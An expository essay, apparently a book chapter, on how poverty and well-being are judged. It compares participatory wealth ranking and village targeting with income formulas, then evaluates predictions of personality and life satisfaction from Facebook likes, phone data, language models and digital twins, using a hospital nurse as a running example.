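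3. Three to five residents from different parts of the community separately sort the cards into piles, from best off to worst off, using as many piles as they like.
4. The facilitator asks each of them what sets one pile apart from the next.
5. To combine the answers, the facilitator divides each household's pile number by the number of piles that resident used, multiplies by 100, and averages the results.

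Suppose a hamlet has five households, and three residents use four, three and five piles. A high score means badly off.

| Household | Income per person a day | Resident A (4 piles) | Resident B (3 piles) | Resident C (5 piles) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice trader | $9.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 26 |
| Teacher | $5.00 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 41 |
| Couple with a son abroad | $3.20 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 59 |
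| Widow with two rented-out fields | $2.40 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 100 |
| Labourer with two grown sons | $1.90 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 74 |

A planner using a $2 poverty line would help the labourer but not the widow, whom all three residents ranked last. The residents might explain that the labourer's sons can earn if he falls ill, while the widow has nobody.

*The Ladder of Life*, a related exercise from the agricultural research network CGIAR, asks focus groups of poor women and men how poverty in their community has changed. Each group describes the best-off households on the top step and the worst-off on the bottom, fills in the steps between, and draws a line above which people no longer count as poor. Members then spread seeds over the steps to show where households stand now and where they stood ten years ago. If 12 of 20 seeds lay below the line then and 9 do now, the group thinks poverty has fallen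 by a quarter ((12 − 9) / 12).

### Chambers on whose view counts

Robert Chambers, of the Institute of Development Studies in Sussex, did much to spread these exercises, which belong to a wider family of methods he calls participatory rural appraisal. In *The Origins and Practice of Participatory Rural Appraisal* (1994), he contrasts it with earlier surveys in which outsiders collected information and took it away. He wants local people to do the analysis themselves and keep the results.

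Chambers (1995) argues in *Poverty and livelihoods* that income dominates the study of poverty for reasons that have little to do with the poor. Economists staff the agencies. The idea of income-poverty comes from industrial countries, where most poor people live on wages or benefits, and it yields a single number that officials can compare across countries. Officials then treat what they have measured as if it were the whole of poverty. Chambers also reports that the researcher Martin Greeley defended the focus on income on its merits, because he thought a broader agenda should wait until absolute poverty was no longer the main problem.

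Chambers's best evidence against relying on income comes from the economist N. S. Jodha, who studied two villages in Rajasthan in the mid-1960s and again in the early 1980s. Villagers gave Jodha 38 criteria for judging whether a household was doing well. The real income per head of 36 households had fallen by more than 5 percent, yet on average these households had improved on 37 of the 38 criteria. The exception was how much milk they drank, as they now sold more of it outside the village. The share of these households in which adults skipped the third meal of the day during the summer shortage fell from 86 to 20 percent. The share in which women and children wore shoes regularly rose from zero to 86 percent.

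This doesn't quite prove that the villagers had different ends from the economists. Harvests in Rajasthan depend on erratic rain, so a family's income over one or two years is a poor guide to how it is faring, and shoes may be better evidence of ordinary prosperity. The criteria about patrons, the rich villagers on whom poorer ones depended, are harder to explain this way. Villagers counted it as progress to borrow from someone other than a patron, even though they would still be in debt.

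Chambers also cites Tony Beck, who asked 58 very poor people in West Bengal whether they valued food or self-respect more. Forty-nine chose self-respect and six chose food. That counts against Greeley, but some may have given this answer to keep their self-respect in front of a visitor. What people do in a famine is better evidence. In Darfur, the researcher Alex de Waal met a woman who was leaving her village and had mixed her millet seed with sand, so that her hungry children wouldn't eat it before she could return and plant it. A planner who counted calories would not have guessed that she put the next harvest first.

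Chambers argues that outsiders know more about what is microscopic, distant or large in scale, while poor people know more about whatever they observe continuously and "are the only experts on their life experiences and priorities". He admits that he, like anyone else who isn't poor, will get some of those priorities wrong. He leaves conflicts of value aside, remarking in a note that he feels free to criticise female genital mutilation but takes offence when a poor person asks what he earns.

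### What income had left out

The largest collection of poor people's own accounts of well-being is Voices of the Poor, a World Bank project that gathered the views of more than 60,000 people. *Crying out for change* (Narayan, Chambers and colleagues, 2000) reports on the part of the project that used open-ended discussions with 20,000 people in 23 countries. Powerlessness, in many forms, was the common theme. People's material wants were modest, and they also valued security, good relations with others, and freedom to choose and act.

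*The Hidden Dimensions of Poverty* (Bray, De Laat and colleagues, 2019) describes a three-year study in Bangladesh, Bolivia, France, Tanzania, the United Kingdom and the United States. The University of Oxford ran it with ATD Fourth World, an anti-poverty movement, and people who had lived in poverty worked on it as researchers. The teams identified nine dimensions of poverty common to all six countries.

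| Group | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Lack of resources | Insufficient and insecure income; lack of decent work; material and social deprivation |
| Relations with other people | Social maltreatment; institutional maltreatment; unrecognised contribution |
| Core experience | Disempowerment; suffering in body, mind and heart; struggle and resistance |

An income survey covers the first group in part and the other six dimensions hardly at all. Institutional maltreatment, for example, includes officials humiliating the people they are supposed to help. Chambers's list adds being cut off from services, being exposed to shocks without the means to cope, and the season of the year. In Zambia, school fees were due when food was short, sickness was common and farm work was heaviest. World Bank researchers learned of this problem by asking people, and a ministry could fix it by changing the due date.

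Some planners have responded. The OECD (2019), which hosted a conference on the Hidden Dimensions study, conceded that experts rarely design poverty measures with poor people. According to MPPN, a network of governments and agencies that measure poverty, the French statistics office then added questions about institutional maltreatment to a national survey.

If people in Bolivia and France name the same nine dimensions, a planner can learn the list once and use it in Tanzania. Anirudh Krishna, a political scientist at Duke University, found similar agreement on a smaller scale. In his Stages of Progress method, a community meeting describes, in order, what a very poor household does with each bit of extra money as it climbs out of poverty. Members then decide at which stage a household stops being poor, and identify the stage each household is at now and was at some years earlier. Krishna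 (2009) reports that meetings in 36 Rajasthan villages gave the same sequence, with luxuries such as a television or jewellery at the end.

*Subjective assessments, participatory methods and poverty dynamics*, also by Krishna, covers more than 25,000 households in 236 communities in India, Kenya, Uganda, Peru and North Carolina. It mainly aimed to learn why households escape or fall into poverty, and illness and the cost of treating it came up so often that Krishna called his 2010 book *One Illness Away*. People's broad ends therefore look much less local than the title of Chambers's section on "the realities of the poor" might suggest, though which of these things a particular family lacks, and why, varies from place to place.

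### Formula against village meeting

If residents know better than a distant office who is badly off, they should be better at choosing whom to help. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, tested this with the Indonesian government in 640 villages. In each they took one neighbourhood, with 54 households on average, and gave about 30 percent of households a single payment of roughly $3. They chose at random how each neighbourhood would pick the recipients:

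- **Formula.** Officials visited every home and recorded 49 facts, such as the type of roof and whether the family had a motorbike. A formula fitted to earlier surveys turned these into a prediction of consumption.
- **Community.** At a meeting, a facilitator hung a string across the room and held up two name cards, asking which household was better off. Residents placed each further card among those already on the string.
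- **Hybrid.** The community ranked everyone, and officials then applied the formula to the households at the bottom.

A separate team had already surveyed the consumption of a sample of households. Alatas and colleagues counted an error whenever a household below about $2 a day received nothing or one above it was paid. The formula misclassified 30 percent of households, and the other two methods about 33 percent. Random selection would have misclassified about 44 percent. In a typical programme, the difference between the methods would hardly have changed the poverty rate, and the meetings identified the very poorest at least as well as the formula did.

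People liked the community method far better. It brought 60 percent fewer complaints, and the share of neighbourhood heads who called the method appropriate rose from 57 to 94 percent. But this is weak evidence that the meetings chose the right people, because residents were just as satisfied where only a few local leaders had done the ranking. They may have been glad that someone local had decided.

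The case that residents had a different idea of poverty is stronger. In the survey, Alatas and colleagues had asked people to rank some of their neighbours in private and to place themselves on a six-step ladder from poorest to richest. The meetings' list matched consumption less well than the formula's list did (a rank correlation of 0.39 against 0.45), but it was closer to the private rankings (0.75 against 0.51) and to people's ratings of themselves (0.45 against 0.34). People's ratings of themselves also agreed more with their neighbours' rankings than with their measured consumption.

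Among households with the same consumption per head, residents ranked widows as poorer than others. They ranked large families as better off, presumably because such families share a kitchen and a roof. They also ranked households related to local leaders as better off, which could expect help in a bad year. Residents ranked families that spent a lot on tobacco and alcohol as poorer, so they don't seem to have punished them for that spending. Alatas and colleagues think villagers were judging how well a household could earn and withstand a shock, which its spending in a given month doesn't show.

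Two findings count against the alternative explanation that residents were trying to judge consumption and doing it badly. First, their private rankings predicted consumption even after controlling for everything in the formula. Second, the facilitators had shuffled the cards so that households came up in random order, and the meetings did slightly better than the formula on the first households and worse on later ones. People probably got tired, since the meetings lasted an hour and forty minutes on average.

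### How much neighbours know

The original experiment paid only three dollars, which is hardly worth cheating for. *Community Targeting at Scale* (Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues, 2025) studies larger sums in Indonesia: a programme that paid each family almost $1,000 over six years, and the emergency payments of 2020, which villages handed out to more than 8 million households. Village meetings still favoured the poor. When one household consumed twice as much as another, its odds of selection were 59 percent lower in the original experiment, 68 percent lower in the $1,000 programme and 38 percent lower in the emergency one, which left out families already receiving other aid. Villages again gave extra weight to widowhood and recent illness.

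Neighbours seem to know much less about one another's recent troubles. Carly Trachtman and her colleagues visited 300 families in ten rice-farming communities in Central Java, where people said they knew most of their neighbours very well. *Are our neighbors really that nosy?*, Trachtman's account of an early version of the work, reports that participants were asked whether three other families had recently suffered a blow such as a bad harvest or a death. They said they didn't know in 43 percent of cases, and when they did answer, they were no more accurate than someone guessing. When they ranked families from poorest to richest, they mostly went by land and other assets.

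The published study, *How much do our neighbors really know?* (Trachtman, Permana and Sahadewo, 2025), likewise found little sign that neighbours know about temporary setbacks. It used the families' own reports as the standard, and a family may count as a setback something its neighbours would consider minor. Even so, neighbours who can't tell who had a bad harvest are unlikely to know who feels humiliated at the clinic.

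Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, compared more methods in southern Bangladesh, using a detailed survey of about 5,000 households. Besides a formula and village meetings, they tried predicting consumption from 1,578 statistics on each person's phone use, and asked people to privately rate themselves and some of their neighbours.

| Method | Rank correlation with consumption | Share of the poorest 21 percent it found |
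|---|---|---|
| Formula using 45 facts about the household | 0.65 | 52% |
| People's ratings of themselves | 0.40 | 30% |
| Phone records | 0.23 | 32% |
| Neighbours' private ratings | 0.23 | 28% |
| Village meeting | 0.15 | 26% |
| Random choice | 0.00 | 21% |

People ranked their own position more accurately than their neighbours did, as Mill would have expected, but a formula based on facts about their houses and belongings was more accurate still. No money depended on these ratings, and Aiken and colleagues doubt that people would rate themselves honestly if it did. Judging accuracy by consumption also favours the formula, which they built to predict consumption. But the formula still did better than the village meeting when they judged both by people's own sense of how much they had. In Indonesia, meetings had come closer than a formula to how people rated themselves, so which method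 does better on this measure may depend on the place or on how facilitators run the meeting.

### Who speaks, and what they hope to get

Bill Cooke and Uma Kothari collected the best-known criticisms of these methods in *Participation: The New Tyranny?* (2001). One is that powerful residents run the meeting and the visitors record those residents' views as the community's. Alatas and colleagues tested this by inviting everyone in some neighbourhoods and, in others, at most seven people chosen by the neighbourhood head. The error rates were the same, and leaders and their relatives were less likely to get money under the community method than under the formula. Trachtman describes the wider evidence as mixed. In Malawi, for instance, local elites took advantage of the process, but this did not make the choice of recipients less accurate.

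An experiment with cash can't show whether elites also influence what a village says it values, because a landlord who gains nothing from a $3 payment may still prefer that nobody mention patrons.

In the same book, the anthropologist David Mosse describes a farm project in western India where villagers soon learned what the project could supply and told its staff they needed those things. The staff could then report that local people had asked for the project. People who expect aid also have a reason to seem poor. Narayanasamy and Manivel, in *The need to cross-check the results of wealth ranking*, describe a group that sorted all 72 households still living in a village into "very poor" (46) and "poor" (26). This may have been accurate, but researchers repeated the exercise with younger villagers the next day to check.

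Ranking gives some protection against exaggerated claims of need when the number of recipients is fixed, because calling everyone poor then benefits no one. Open questions about needs, which produced the long lists in Voices of the Poor, lack this protection. Still, it is hard to see what people in six countries stood to gain by telling researchers that officials treat them with contempt, since no agency was offering them better treatment in return.

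Rankings from different villages are also hard to compare. The last household in a prosperous village may live better than the tenth from last in a poor one, but the cards give only the order. Indonesian officials therefore had to use other data to decide how many households each neighbourhood could choose. If they had used the formula to pick the poorest households regardless of neighbourhood, it would have beaten the meetings by about six percentage points instead of three. Hargreaves et al. tried to make rankings comparable in eight villages with nearly 10,000 households by combining them with residents' descriptions of each level of poverty. This helps an official who has to divide money between districts, but the more he standardises the descriptions, the closer he comes to the fixed index that Chambers objected to.

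### Wants that poverty has shaped

Another objection is that even people who speak freely may not report a lack they have learned to live with, a problem known as adaptive preferences. The economist Amartya Sen's *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) cites a survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5 percent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 percent of widows, though widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal. Sen concluded that neither contentment nor what people say they want is a safe measure of how they are doing.

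The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They seem not to have thought of this as an injustice until a government programme brought them together to discuss it. Nussbaum therefore wants governments to guarantee everyone a list of central capabilities, such as bodily health and a say in political life, whether or not people complain of lacking them. People may then choose whether to use these capabilities.

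Serene Khader accepts that adaptive preferences exist but objects to treating the people who have them as confused about their own good. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she argues that many are choosing the best of their bad options. A mother may want her daughter to undergo genital cutting because an uncut girl can't marry and marriage is the only secure living available, even if she doesn't think cutting is good for the girl's health. On Khader's account, an outsider has reason to question a preference when it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing and the person would probably give it up under better conditions. The outsider should then ask her what she is giving up and what she gets in return, and work out a remedy with her.

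This seems right about the mother, and it makes asking more important, since a planner who only banned cutting would leave the girl without a husband or a living. It works less well for the Bengali widows, who did not say they were trading their health for anything. A doctor would learn more about them than an interviewer would, as with a diabetic patient whose feet are numb. Even planners who go by people's own values, as pragmatic subjectivists do, would need the doctor.

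Wealth ranking can also miss such people because each card stands for a whole household. A daughter-in-law who eats last in a comfortable home will be ranked near the top. An income survey has the same fault, and someone would have to talk to her alone to correct it.

### What people could put into words

The researchers learned almost everything in these studies from what people told them. Jodha's villagers listed 38 criteria, and the Zambian complaint about school fees can be stated in one sentence. Most of this knowledge was therefore dispersed rather than tacit, and officials lacked it because they had asked about something else. Some communities have practical know-how that nobody can write out, but their standards for a good life seem much easier to state.

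Ranking households with cards drew out more than a direct question would have. A resident who could not define poverty can usually say which of two families is worse off, and then why, much as the witnesses Polanyi described could choose among pictures of noses. Some of what residents knew may still have gone unsaid. Indonesian villagers spent fifteen minutes brainstorming the marks of a poor household before they ranked anyone, but only the economists' statistical analysis showed how much being a widow counted. Researchers could test how much of this knowledge was tacit by asking residents to state their criteria and the weight of each, then checking how well these predict their rankings. If the stated weights did much worse than weights estimated from the rankings, the difference would be a measure of what people knew and couldn't say.

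The method also works best for what neighbours have in common. A few retired nurses could probably come up with "unrecognised contribution" in an afternoon, and it would be a useful heading for the benefits office to add to its staff survey. The office would then learn what nurses tend to miss when they leave, but Marta would still have to say how much of it she could bear to lose.

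## Predicting personality, mood and life satisfaction from personal data

Rather than wait for Marta's answer, the benefits office could try to work it out from the pay, medical and phone records it already holds. For more than a decade, researchers have tested how well such records predict a person's character, moods and satisfaction with life. Their results are easy to misread. One well-known paper from 2013 reports both "95%" and "0.17", and a manager who saw only the first number would badly overestimate what the office could learn.

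### How to read a correlation

Most of these studies report the correlation between a model's predictions and people's own answers. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance in those answers that the predictions account for. A correlation of 0.36, for example, means they account for about 13 percent of the variance.

The size of the errors shrinks even more slowly. If people's answers have a standard deviation of s, someone who guesses the average for everybody has a typical error of s. Using predictions with a correlation of r reduces it to

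s × √(1 − r²)

If nurses rate their life satisfaction from 1 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2, guessing the average for every nurse gives a typical error of 2 points. A model whose predictions have a correlation of 0.36 with the ratings reduces that error to 1.87 points.

No model could predict people's reported life satisfaction perfectly, because people don't always give the same answer twice. In "The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures" (2008), Alan Krueger and David Schkade asked 229 women how satisfied they were with their lives and asked them again two weeks later. The two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.59. Few people's lives change much in two weeks, so most of the disagreement is probably noise, such as the effect of someone's mood when they answered.

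This noise sets the reliability ceiling. If 59 percent of the variance in the nurses' answers is stable and the rest is noise, a perfect model of the stable part would explain 59 percent of the variance and correlate √0.59, or 0.77, with what they wrote. Its predictions would still typically be off by 2 × √(1 − 0.59), or 1.28 points. The model with a correlation of 0.36 explains 13 percent of the variance, about a fifth of what any model could explain.

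| Correlation | Variance explained | Share of the stable part | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 2.00 |
| 0.17 | 3% | 5% | 1.97 |
| 0.36 | 13% | 22% | 1.87 |
| 0.77 (the ceiling) | 59% | 100% | 1.28 |

Accuracy percentages need even more care. Khan, Hasan and colleagues (2024) predicted whether people in a Danish government survey were satisfied with their lives, and were right 93.8 percent of the time. But most people in such surveys are satisfied. If 93 in every 100 were, a program that always predicted "satisfied" would be right 93 percent of the time. Their model scored 73 percent on macro F1, a measure that gives the satisfied and dissatisfied groups equal weight.

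### What Facebook likes gave away

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used the Facebook likes of 58,466 American volunteers, about 170 each, to predict what they had said about themselves in profiles and questionnaires. Likes were public by default at the time. The researchers reduced 55,814 different likes to 100 underlying patterns, used regression to make predictions from them, and tested every prediction on people whose data had not been used to fit the model.

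The 95 percent figure means that, given one Black and one white user picked at random, the model could identify which was which 95 times in 100. For a gay and a straight man, the figure was 88. Fewer than 5 percent of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay page, so the predictions rarely relied on obvious clues. Liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence, though the two have no obvious connection.

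Predictions of scores were weaker. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.75 for age, 0.43 for the personality trait of openness and 0.40 for extraversion. It was lowest for satisfaction with life, at 0.17, or 3 percent of the variance. Kosinski and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire picked up passing moods, while likes build up over a long time and may reflect only long-term happiness. That may be part of the explanation, but people can also keep liking the same bands when their marriage is in trouble.

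They also point out that the 0.43 for openness is close to 0.50, the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. They conclude that a person's likes are roughly as informative about openness as a test score. This is fair as a comparison with taking the test a second time, but a model that perfectly predicted the stable part of the scores would correlate √0.50, or 0.71, with them. The likes explained 18 percent of the variance in scores, a little over a third of the 50 percent that was stable.

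Later work predicted life satisfaction somewhat better. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2017), in *Building a profile of subjective well-being for social media users*, used the wording of people's Facebook posts instead of their likes and reached the 0.36 in the table. For personality, *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues in which the average correlations for the five main traits ranged from 0.29 to 0.40.

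The result that attracted the most attention compared a model's personality judgements with those of people's friends. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) used data from 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. Some volunteers' Facebook friends also filled in a questionnaire about them. The friends' judgements correlated 0.49 with the volunteers' own answers, and the model's correlated 0.56. Only spouses came close to the model, according to Stanford News' *New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of personality than friends*.

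The model had an advantage because it had learned from thousands of completed questionnaires how people with particular likes describe themselves, which the friends had not. Accuracy was also measured against the volunteers' own answers, so the 0.56 can't show that the model's ratings were more accurate than theirs. Another finding comes closer to showing that. The model's ratings predicted such things as substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than the friends' ratings did, and for some outcomes better than the volunteers' ratings of themselves. So records can sometimes correct a self-description, as Marta's blood pressure readings might if she called herself a calm person.

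### Phones, wristbands and new people

Unlike personality, mood can change within a day, but phones can collect data throughout the day because people carry them nearly everywhere. In 2013 Robert LiKamWa and colleagues presented MoodScope, which estimated the daily mood of 32 people over two months from their calls, messages, browsing and location. A general model began at 66 percent accuracy, and models trained on each person's own mood reports reached 93 percent.

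Joost Asselbergs and colleagues (2016) tried to repeat this with 27 students over six weeks. The models they built for each student did worse than simple guesses that used no phone data. Most people's mood is close to normal on most days, so guessing their usual mood is hard to improve on, and a model's high accuracy can look more impressive than it is.

Applying a model to new people is harder still. In *GLOBEM* (2022), Xuhai Xu and colleagues gathered phone and wristband data from more than 500 people at two institutions over two years. They rebuilt nine published methods for detecting depression, trained them on one group and tested them on another. The methods did hardly better than assigning everyone to the larger category. Eight general techniques for making models work on new data did no better, and the team's own new method did only slightly better.

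The hospital's wellness scheme holds years of Marta's step counts but no record of how she felt. To fit a model to her, the office would have to ask her to log her mood for a few months. The model would then have learned what a bad week looks like for a working nurse. Fewer calls and shorter walks might mean exhaustion now, but next year they might mean that she is spending time with her sister.

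### Why life outcomes are hard to predict

Larger events might be easier to predict than moods, because their causes build up over years. The Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, tested this. Researchers had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child around 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 facts about each family, recorded up to the child's ninth year. For half the families, they also supplied six outcomes from when the child was fifteen, including school marks, eviction and whether the main carer had lost a job. The teams had to predict the same outcomes for the other half.

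The best entries explained about 23 percent of the variance in material hardship, 19 percent in school marks and around 5 percent in each of the other four outcomes. Explaining 5 percent of the variance reduces the typical error by less than 3 percent. A simple regression on four facts, three about the mother at the birth and one from the child's ninth year, did nearly as well as the best entry. Although the teams used very different methods, their predictions were much closer to one another than to what happened to the families.

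Some of the organisers later helped to interview 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. In "The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks" (2024), Ian Lundberg and colleagues distinguish two sources of error. The records may lack what matters, because nobody asked about it, because the answer was too rough, or because it happened after the last interview. Even when the records contain what matters, there may be too few families for a model to learn the pattern. Adding families helps only with the second problem. A parent could have supplied some of the missing facts in a sentence, as Marta could tell the office about her promise to her sister, but nobody could have told the interviewers about a later event such as a car crash.

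Asking people more questions improves predictions of their life satisfaction. In "Human Wellbeing and Machine Learning", Ekaterina Oparina and colleagues (2022) used surveys of more than a million people in Germany, Britain and the United States. Machine-learning algorithms predicted life satisfaction only slightly better than ordinary regression, but using many more facts about each person doubled the predictive power of both methods.

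### Language models and life satisfaction

All of these methods need thousands of people's answers to learn from. A language model can guess without them because it has already learned a great deal from text about how people live. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being—But Not Equally Everywhere*, gave four language models profiles of people from the World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries. Each profile described a person's income, health, work and attitudes, and the models had to predict that person's life satisfaction from 1 to 10.

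Across 64,000 people in 64 countries, the language models' predictions of life satisfaction were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for ordinary regression. Regression had the advantage of being fitted to other people's answers in the same survey. But the largest gap, 0.43 points, is about the size of the effect that unemployment or marriage has on reported satisfaction. The errors were largest for people who rated their lives at 4 or below, the group that an office concerned with well-being most needs to find.

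The language models also underrated how much satisfaction depends on income and on feeling free to run one's own life, and most of them overrated education. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that the models were relying on how closely words are associated in text. To test this, they gave the models fabricated research findings about absurd experiences such as hearing unicorn voices and having a dinosaur for a companion, one supposedly good for satisfaction and the other bad. They then asked about cases worded to fall between the two. The predictions of three of the four models shifted smoothly from one end to the other, though the models had no information about the cases in between.

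*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion but Largely Preserve Its Socioeconomic Structure* (Powdthavee, 2026) repeated the exercise with six newer models and 93,901 people. All six models correctly predicted that richer people are more satisfied on average, though they somewhat overstated the difference. They also correctly predicted that satisfaction varies more among poor people than among rich people.

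But within each income group the predictions varied too little. The standard deviation of people's real answers averaged 2.17 points, while the standard deviations of the models' predictions were between 0.86 and 1.64, which is 24 to 60 percent smaller.

Some shrinking of the spread is sensible, because a forecaster who knows little about people should keep every guess near the average. The predictions of an ordinary regression have a spread equal to r times the spread of the real answers, so a model whose predictions correlated 0.4 with the answers should shrink the spread by about 60 percent. Powdthavee found that regression shrank the spread too. The model that shrank it least, Gemini 3.8 Flash, may have known more about the people or guessed more erratically. With only one prediction per person, Powdthavee couldn't tell which.

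Suppose the nurses in Marta's income group average 7, with a standard deviation of 2.17, and their answers roughly follow a bell curve. About one in twenty would rate her life at 3 or lower. If a model shrinks that spread by 60 percent, practically none of its predictions will be that low. The office would see a group of nurses who all seem to be doing reasonably well, and Marta's predicted score would look like the others' even if she rated her life at 3 or lower.

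The model would also miss a nurse at the top of the scale who is happier on the ward than her circumstances suggest. A predicted 7 for Marta therefore mostly reflects how satisfied people like her are. Such predictions could still help the hospital decide which groups of nurses to talk to, since the models did identify where satisfaction varies most.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model given one person's data and asked to answer as that person would. It may draw on hundreds of facts, compared with a few dozen in a survey profile. Companies sell panels of twins for market research, and some doctors have proposed similar models to predict which treatment an unconscious patient would choose.

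In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins of 2,058 Americans who had each answered about 500 questions over several weeks. They tested the twins on 88 held-back questions that the participants had answered twice. On a scale where 100 means the same answer and 0 means the furthest possible answer, the twins scored 71.72 against the participants' answers. The participants scored 81.72 against their own earlier answers, so the twins' score was 88 percent of theirs.

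Random guessing scored 59.17, so the twins were further from being copies than their score suggests. They covered 12.55 of the 22.55 points between guessing and people's own consistency, or 56 percent. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) tested a predictor that ignores the person and gives everyone other people's average answer to each question. In the paper's recalculation, this predictor scored 75.6 and the twins scored 72.7.

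The team that built the twins soon ran a tougher test, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). They invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods and sharing news, and compared full twins with models that had less information.

| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
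|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and party | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The hundreds of extra answers added almost nothing to accuracy but did improve the correlation. To explain this, Peng and colleagues give the example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their backgrounds might predict 3 for both, missing each by one point. A full twin might predict 3 and 5, which also misses each by one point but puts them in the right order.

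On a question about lack of control, the correlation between people's answers and those of their digital twins, which are models given personal data, rose from 0.105 with background facts to 0.555 with the full record. This may be because the full records included questionnaires on anxiety and depression. But the average correlation was 0.197, which corresponds to only 4 percent of the variance. The twins' answers varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of a model with no personal data than to those of the people they represented. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes.

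Digital twins can also answer differently from the people they model. Toubia and colleagues asked about a vaccine that had a 5 percent chance of killing the patient but protected against a flu that had a 10 percent chance of doing so. About 45 percent of the people refused the vaccine, but only 4 percent of their twins did.

Low correlations might only mean that people answer inconsistently, in which case no twin could do much better. Ahn and colleagues tested this with questions that participants had answered twice, looking at how each person's answers differed from the average answer to each question. About 61 percent of the variance in these differences was stable, and the twins explained about 5 percent. Most of the stable part was specific to the question. For example, knowing that someone tends to give high ratings doesn't predict that she likes jazz more than most people do and coriander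 less.

A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 percent of this question-specific part, and the twin recovered about 10 percent. So an outsider could have learned much of what the twins missed by asking the person.

Correcting the shrunken spread doesn't solve the problem either. In the 19 new studies, a model trained further on people's answers gave predictions with 93 percent of the human spread, up from 63 percent. But by Ahn and colleagues' measure, it recovered less than half as much of what was specific to each person. It predicted the right number of unusual people but often misidentified who they were.

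Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) report more favourable results in *Synthetic Personalities*. They built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested the twins on 183 withheld questions. The best correlation was 0.59, three times the figure from the 19 studies, and correlations generally rose as the twins received more personal data. But the researchers drew the test questions at random from the same survey, so a twin that already had a person's answers about her job and flat had to predict further details of the same life. Fewer than 4 percent of the test questions concerned attitudes, values or personality.

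Choosing the right data may matter as much as having more of it. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) predicted whether people would buy particular products at particular prices. Replacing a person's whole survey record with evidence from seven questions, four about restraint in spending and three about a taste for unusual brands, raised accuracy on 30 new people and 20 new products. It rose from 57 to 62 percent for answers from one week and from 56 to 63 percent for answers from another. Chance accuracy was 50 percent, and people repeated their own answers 85 percent of the time. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026), by the same researchers, tested a different short profile on a wider set of questions and found a gain of only about 1.2 points, most of it from the section on what the person values.

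Twins therefore seem to do best when a question is close to something the person has already answered. Ahn and colleagues found this pattern within a single survey, where twins captured far more of what was specific to a person on questions about public policy than on other questions. The office has never asked Marta anything like how much pension she would give up to live beside her sister, so her twin would probably answer as a typical nurse with a sister would.

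### Predicting an answer and improving a life

Suppose the office nevertheless had a twin that always predicted Marta's survey answers correctly, and that it predicted a 6 for next year. The office would still not know whether to recommend retirement, because it would need to compare her answer if she retired with her answer if she stayed, and only one of those could ever be checked.

Most models estimate the effect of a change by comparing different people. If retired nurses rate their lives at 7.5 and working nurses at 7, a model will predict a higher score for Marta when someone changes "employed" to "retired" in her profile. But nurses who retired early may have had richer husbands or better health, and would have been more satisfied anyway. Powdthavee made the same kind of edit to income, moving each of 2,000 profiles through all ten income groups and leaving everything else unchanged.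 One model's predictions rose by 0.15 points per step. This shows how the model responds to the income in a profile, but is weak evidence of how a pay rise would affect the person.

Experiments can test whether digital twins respond to a change as people do. Peng and colleagues report that the twins in *Twin-2K-500* reproduced only about half the experimental effects found in the human participants. The language models that Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested overrate education and underrate freedom, so a hospital planner who relied on them might pay for evening courses when the nurses lacked a say in their rosters.

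Reported satisfaction is only evidence of well-being, and a planner can raise the score without improving anyone's life. If nurses are gloomier in February than in June, the planner could raise their score by moving the survey from February to June. A good model could easily have predicted the answers of the Bengali widows who hardly ever said they were ill, but a doctor would have learned nothing about their health from its predictions.

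But a planner can learn what helps even if they can't predict anyone's satisfaction score. If 200 nurses applied for early retirement and the hospital had money for 100, it could draw lots and compare the two groups two years later. The groups would be alike except for the draw, so a difference in their average satisfaction would be an effect of the offer, even if individual scores were still hard to predict.

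Personal data would then be more useful. Suppose half the nurses who retired gained 1.5 points and half lost 1. The office could search its records for anything it knew before the draw that distinguished the two halves, such as age, ward or years of service. If the difference was whether a nurse had someone nearby who needed her, the office could find it only if it had asked nurses about this.

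## What models of a person's preferences capture and what they miss

The office might not need to ask nurses what they care about if it could infer this from choices they have already made. It could try to do this with a preference model, a statistical model that is fitted to choices or ratings and predicts what a person or group will prefer. Online shops use such models to decide what to show first. AI companies ask people which of two answers is better, fit a model to the replies, and then train a chatbot to write answers that the model scores highly.

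### From choices to scores

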